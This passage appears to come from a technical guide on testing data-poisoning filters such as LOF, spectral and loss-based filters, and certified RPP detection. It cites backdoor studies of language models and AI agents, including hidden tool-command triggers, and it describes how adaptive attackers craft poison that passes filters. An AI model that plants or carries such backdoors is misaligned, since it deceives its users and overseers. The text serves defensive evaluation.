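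A small test gives only a rough estimate of a filter's miss rate. If a filter catches all of 20 lone points, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). If it catches all of 300, that limit falls to 1%. The points in a group of 200 near-copies get similar scores, so the filter tends to remove nearly all of them or nearly none. A user therefore learns more from testing many groups in different places than from testing one large group.

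Planting poison doesn't show how well the filter works against kinds of attack that weren't planted, or against an attacker who designs poison to pass it. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. A user can imitate such an attacker by generating many candidate poison points, discarding those that the filter would remove, and planting the most damaging of the rest.

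### Counting the clean examples lost

The user can measure what share of clean examples the filter removes by running it on trusted examples that are not part of the reference data. The user can't measure this on the real data, because they can't tell which of the removed examples are clean and which are poisoned.

A low overall loss of clean data can hide a large loss in one group. In the example above, the filter discards 0.94% of the clean data. If 500 of the 940 discarded emails come from a group of 1,000 in a minority language, that group loses half its examples, while the rest of the clean data loses 0.4%. The count should therefore be broken down by class and by each recorded attribute, such as language, source or date.

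Most of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed do not discuss what the defence does when there is no attack. The reviewers ran 15 defences themselves. Without poisoned data, average accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, ranged from 4% to 82% depending on the defence, so the worst defence does more harm than most attacks.

Counting the examples lost to the filter does not show whether they mattered. Losing a thousand near-duplicates can harm a model less than losing the last ten examples of a rare kind. Counting also misses losses in any subgroup that nobody recorded.

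### Retraining

Retraining shows how the remaining poison affects the model. The user trains one model on the data containing the planted poison and another on the same data after filtering. A third model, trained on the unfiltered data with the same number of examples removed at random, separates the effect of the filter from the effect of having less data.

Each model needs two tests, which *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes in a simple form for a backdoor triggered by a small white square. The first measures the ordinary error on an unmodified test set. The second adds the square to images from every class except the target class and measures the attack's success rate, which is the share of these images that the model assigns to the target class. Target-class images are excluded because a correct answer on one of them would count as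 a success for the attacker. The baseline is the rate for a model trained without the trigger, since it will also assign some of these images to the target class by mistake.

Measuring only attack success or only accuracy on clean images can mislead. With 1% of CIFAR-100 poisoned, Abad and colleagues found that the AIBD defence cut average attack success to 0.1%, but the defended models classified only 3% of clean images correctly. Spectral Signatures, an outlier filter, kept accuracy at 58%, but the attack still succeeded 64% of the time. They observed that outlier filters often preserve accuracy but let through enough poison to keep the backdoor working.

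One retraining is also not enough to judge a filter. When Abad and colleagues repeated one attack ten times, accuracy barely changed for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* used a single fixed random seed, which lets others reproduce its results but does not show how much they vary between seeds.

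The main limitation is that users can measure attack success only for a known trigger. Good results with planted triggers are therefore evidence about similar attacks, but not about any real backdoor that may already be in the data.

### Why the number left can matter more than the share

The filter in the example cuts the share of poison from 0.1% to 0.04%. Whether that helps depends on whether the attack needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples.

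The success of one kind of backdoor in language models depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise.

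The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also barely changed how often the attack succeeded.

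If an attack needs T poison points and a filter catches a share r of them, the attacker has to plant

T / (1 − r)

For T = 250, the attacker needs to insert 625 documents if the filter catches 60% of them, and 5,000 if it catches 95%. The filter therefore makes the attack harder but does not rule it out, and collecting more clean data does not help. Filtering is also much harder at this scale. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would hold about 155 million documents. A filter that removed 1% would discard about 1.55 million documents to catch at most 250 poisoned ones, or one in 6,200.

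The 250 figure is not a general threshold. Anthropic notes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue hidden commands to its tools. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered rather than their share, but this backdoor needed more than 250.

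It can also be much lower. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, planted as few as 18 altered images among handwritten digits, and found that the same number of images did more damage when the classes differed more in size. The 40 poison points left in the example could therefore be harmless or enough for the attack to work, and the only way to find out is to retrain with that many planted points.

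### Repeating with other settings

Running the filter again with other values of k and other reference subsets shows how much the result depends on those settings. The comparison should cover both the planted poison caught and the real examples removed. If each run removes 1,000 of 100,000 examples, two random selections would share about 10, so an overlap of 900 means the ranking is stable, and an overlap of 300 means the settings decide much of the result.

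Examples whose scores change with k are often the most informative. An example with an ordinary score at k = 20 and a high one at k = 200 probably belongs to a group of between 20 and 200 examples. Sorting such examples by similarity can reveal a planted group that no single run would show.

This check reveals masking and results that depend on an arbitrary choice of k, but not poison that looks ordinary at every setting. A user who tries ten settings and keeps the one that caught the most planted poison will overestimate how well the filter works, because that setting did best partly by luck. A fair estimate requires testing the chosen setting on a fresh batch of planted poison.

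### Inspecting the top-ranked examples

Reading the examples with the highest scores takes little time and reveals errors that summary figures don't show. Broken files, a wrongly scaled feature and a genuine but rare kind of example are usually easy to spot. A reversed score is also easy to spot, because the supposed outliers look typical. If 60 of the 1,000 removed examples are poisoned, a random sample of 100 removed examples should contain about six poisoned ones.

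A reviewer will recognise a visible patch or an obviously wrong label, but not a faint trigger or an image that still fits its label. Inspection also cannot show that the remaining data are clean. If 40 poison points remain among 99,000 examples, a random sample of 1,000 contains 0.4 of them on average and none about two-thirds of the time. It is more useful to review examples just below the cut-off, where missed poison may be more common.

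### Comparing LOF with other filters

Running a second filter on the same planted poisoned examples shows whether LOF was the right choice. Each of the usual alternatives relies on a different assumption.

| Filter | Assumption about poison | When to prefer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LOF | Its surroundings are sparser than those of its neighbours | Clean clusters differ in density, and trusted data exist or groups are smaller than k |
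| k-NN distance | It is far from other points on one scale for the whole data set | Clean data are about equally dense everywhere, or poison may lie beside a sparse region |
| Isolation forest | A few random cuts on single features separate it | Very large tables in which poison has extreme values |
| Spectral | Many poison points shift the embedding in the same direction | A large group within one class |
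| Loss-based | The network learns it unusually fast or unusually slowly | The user can afford to train a network and knows which kind of poison to expect |

The k-NN distance score is the natural first comparison, because it needs the same neighbour search and did about as well as LOF or SLOF in most of the Spambase, MNIST and CLIP tests. If LOF does not catch more planted poison than the k-NN score does, the k-NN score is preferable because it is easier to explain and set up.

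A spectral filter takes the embeddings of one class, subtracts their average, finds the direction in which they vary most and removes the examples farthest along it. If a share ε of the class is poison and lies Δ away from the clean examples, the poison adds

ε(1 − ε) · Δ²

to the variance in that direction. Suppose that the clean variance is 1 in most directions and 2 in the widest, and that Δ is 20. In a class of 10,000, a group of 100 poison points adds about 4, so the filter picks the right direction. A group of 10 adds only 0.4, and the filter looks in the wrong one. Spectral filters therefore need a large group, whereas LOF fails once a group outgrows k. A user can run both and remove whatever either one flags, which covers more attacks but may discard up to the sum of their clean losses.

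Loss-based filters measure how well a network fits each example during training. A network usually learns a trigger quickly, so triggered examples have a low loss. An example with a flipped label tends to have a high loss, because its label conflicts with those of the examples around it. The user therefore has to know whether to remove the examples with the lowest loss or the highest. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) notes that most low-loss examples in a backdoored data set are poisoned, but that some clean ones have a similar loss, so no fixed threshold separates the two exactly. Its method uses the low-loss examples to train a deliberately backdoored model, then uses that model to find more poisoned examples.

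Lin and colleagues tested a spectral filter and a loss-based filter on CIFAR-10, but not LOF. When nine classes were half as large as the tenth, the spectral filter caught 56% of images with a simple patch and the loss-based filter caught 24%. When the nine classes were a hundred times smaller than the tenth, these figures fell to 30% and 0%. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, the spectral filter caught 8% in the first case and none in the second. The loss-based filter caught none in either case. Any comparison of filters should therefore use the class sizes of the real data.

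### What general benchmarks can and cannot tell

The newest and largest comparison of outlier detectors on data with known outliers is *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 methods on 2,446 tables. LOF had an average rank of 6.20 (1 is best), slightly ahead of the k-NN distance score at 6.68 and well ahead of the isolation forest at 9.56. OutFormer, a neural network trained in advance to detect outliers, came first with 4.84. LOF's rank varied widely between tables, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so its small average lead over the k-NN distance score is a poor guide to which will do better on a particular data set.

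Earlier comparisons ranked the methods differently. *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, 2023) compared 32 methods on 52 data sets. The k-NN distance score did best on data sets with local outliers, which Breunig and colleagues had designed LOF to detect, and a variant of the isolation forest did best on those with global outliers. ADBench, published in 2022 and long the standard benchmark, used 57 data sets and found no significant differences between unsupervised methods. Ding and colleagues argue that ADBench's outliers mostly resemble random noise added to every feature, which favours simple distance scores.

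Part of the disagreement may come from the reference data. Ding and colleagues gave every method training data without outliers, as if trusted data were available. This prevents masking, which harms LOF more than the k-NN distance score. LOF's good rank is therefore weak evidence that it works well when a filter has to use the suspect data as its own reference.

There are stronger reasons why a detector's rank on natural outliers does not carry over to planted ones. An attacker can try many candidates and submit those that pass the filter, whereas nobody chose the natural outliers for their low scores. The two collections of real data in *MacrOData* also include only data sets in which a classifier trained on the labels could tell the outliers apart, but an attacker can make a change that the features do not capture at all. Finally, the benchmarks measure the quality of a whole ranking, while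 a defender needs to know how many poison points remain after the filter removes the highest-scoring points.

The closest match to poisoning is the part of *MacrOData* that treats one class as normal and examples of other classes as outliers. Detecting randomly flipped labels is much the same task for a class-wise filter with trusted reference data. *MacrOData* has no such counterpart for groups of poisoned examples, triggers, or label flips chosen for their effect.

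*RIFT* (2026), which presents a new tree-based detector, leaves LOF and the k-NN distance score out of its comparison on data sets with more than 20,000 points or 500 features because both methods took too long. Many collections of embeddings exceed both limits, and for data sets of that size the paper's results cannot help a user choose between LOF and an isolation forest.

### Certified detection of poisoned examples

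A certified method comes with a proof that it will detect certain poison or limit its false alarms. Lin and colleagues propose one for backdoors, called randomized probability perturbation (RPP). It first trains a network briefly on the suspect data, so the network learns any trigger. It then adds random noise to each image three times and records the largest change in any class probability, averaged over the three. A trigger tends to hold the prediction steady, so RPP treats images with unusually small changes as suspicious.

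The cut-off comes from trusted images. If n of them come from the same source as the clean images under test, and the user accepts an error rate α, the expected share of clean images that the filter flags is at most

α + 1/(n + 1)

With α = 5% and n = 100, that is about 6%. The reasoning does not depend on how the score is calculated, so it also applies to LOF with a percentile cut-off.

In the experiments, however, the share of clean images flagged reached 31%. With 100 trusted images, chance would typically move the rate by only 2 or 3 percentage points, so the condition must have failed. One possible cause is that the network had trained on the suspect images but not on the trusted ones, which could make its predictions for the suspect images steadier. An LOF filter has the same weakness if it uses embeddings from a network trained only on the suspect data. Users can address this by including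 the trusted examples in that training, or by checking the false-alarm rate on other clean examples from the network's training data.

The guarantee of detection is weaker than it sounds. It covers triggers of at least a certain size,

size ≥ σ · [Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the probability that the network assigns a triggered image to the target class, q is an upper limit on how often it assigns the noisy image without the trigger to that class, and ζ is an upper limit on how much noise changes the prediction for the triggered image. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.49 and q = 0.2, the minimum size is 0.84. But a defender cannot observe ζ, so Lin and colleagues substitute the filter's own cut-off. This assumes that triggered images fall below the cut-off, which is what the guarantee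 was supposed to establish. A trigger that stops working when noise is added would pass the filter, however large it was.

RPP still performed well in the main tests, catching at least 84% of images with a simple patch. Lin and colleagues also tested it against attackers who knew the scoring rule. Against weak triggers in 10% of the data, RPP caught 99.7% of the poisoned images when the classes were equal in size, but only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest.
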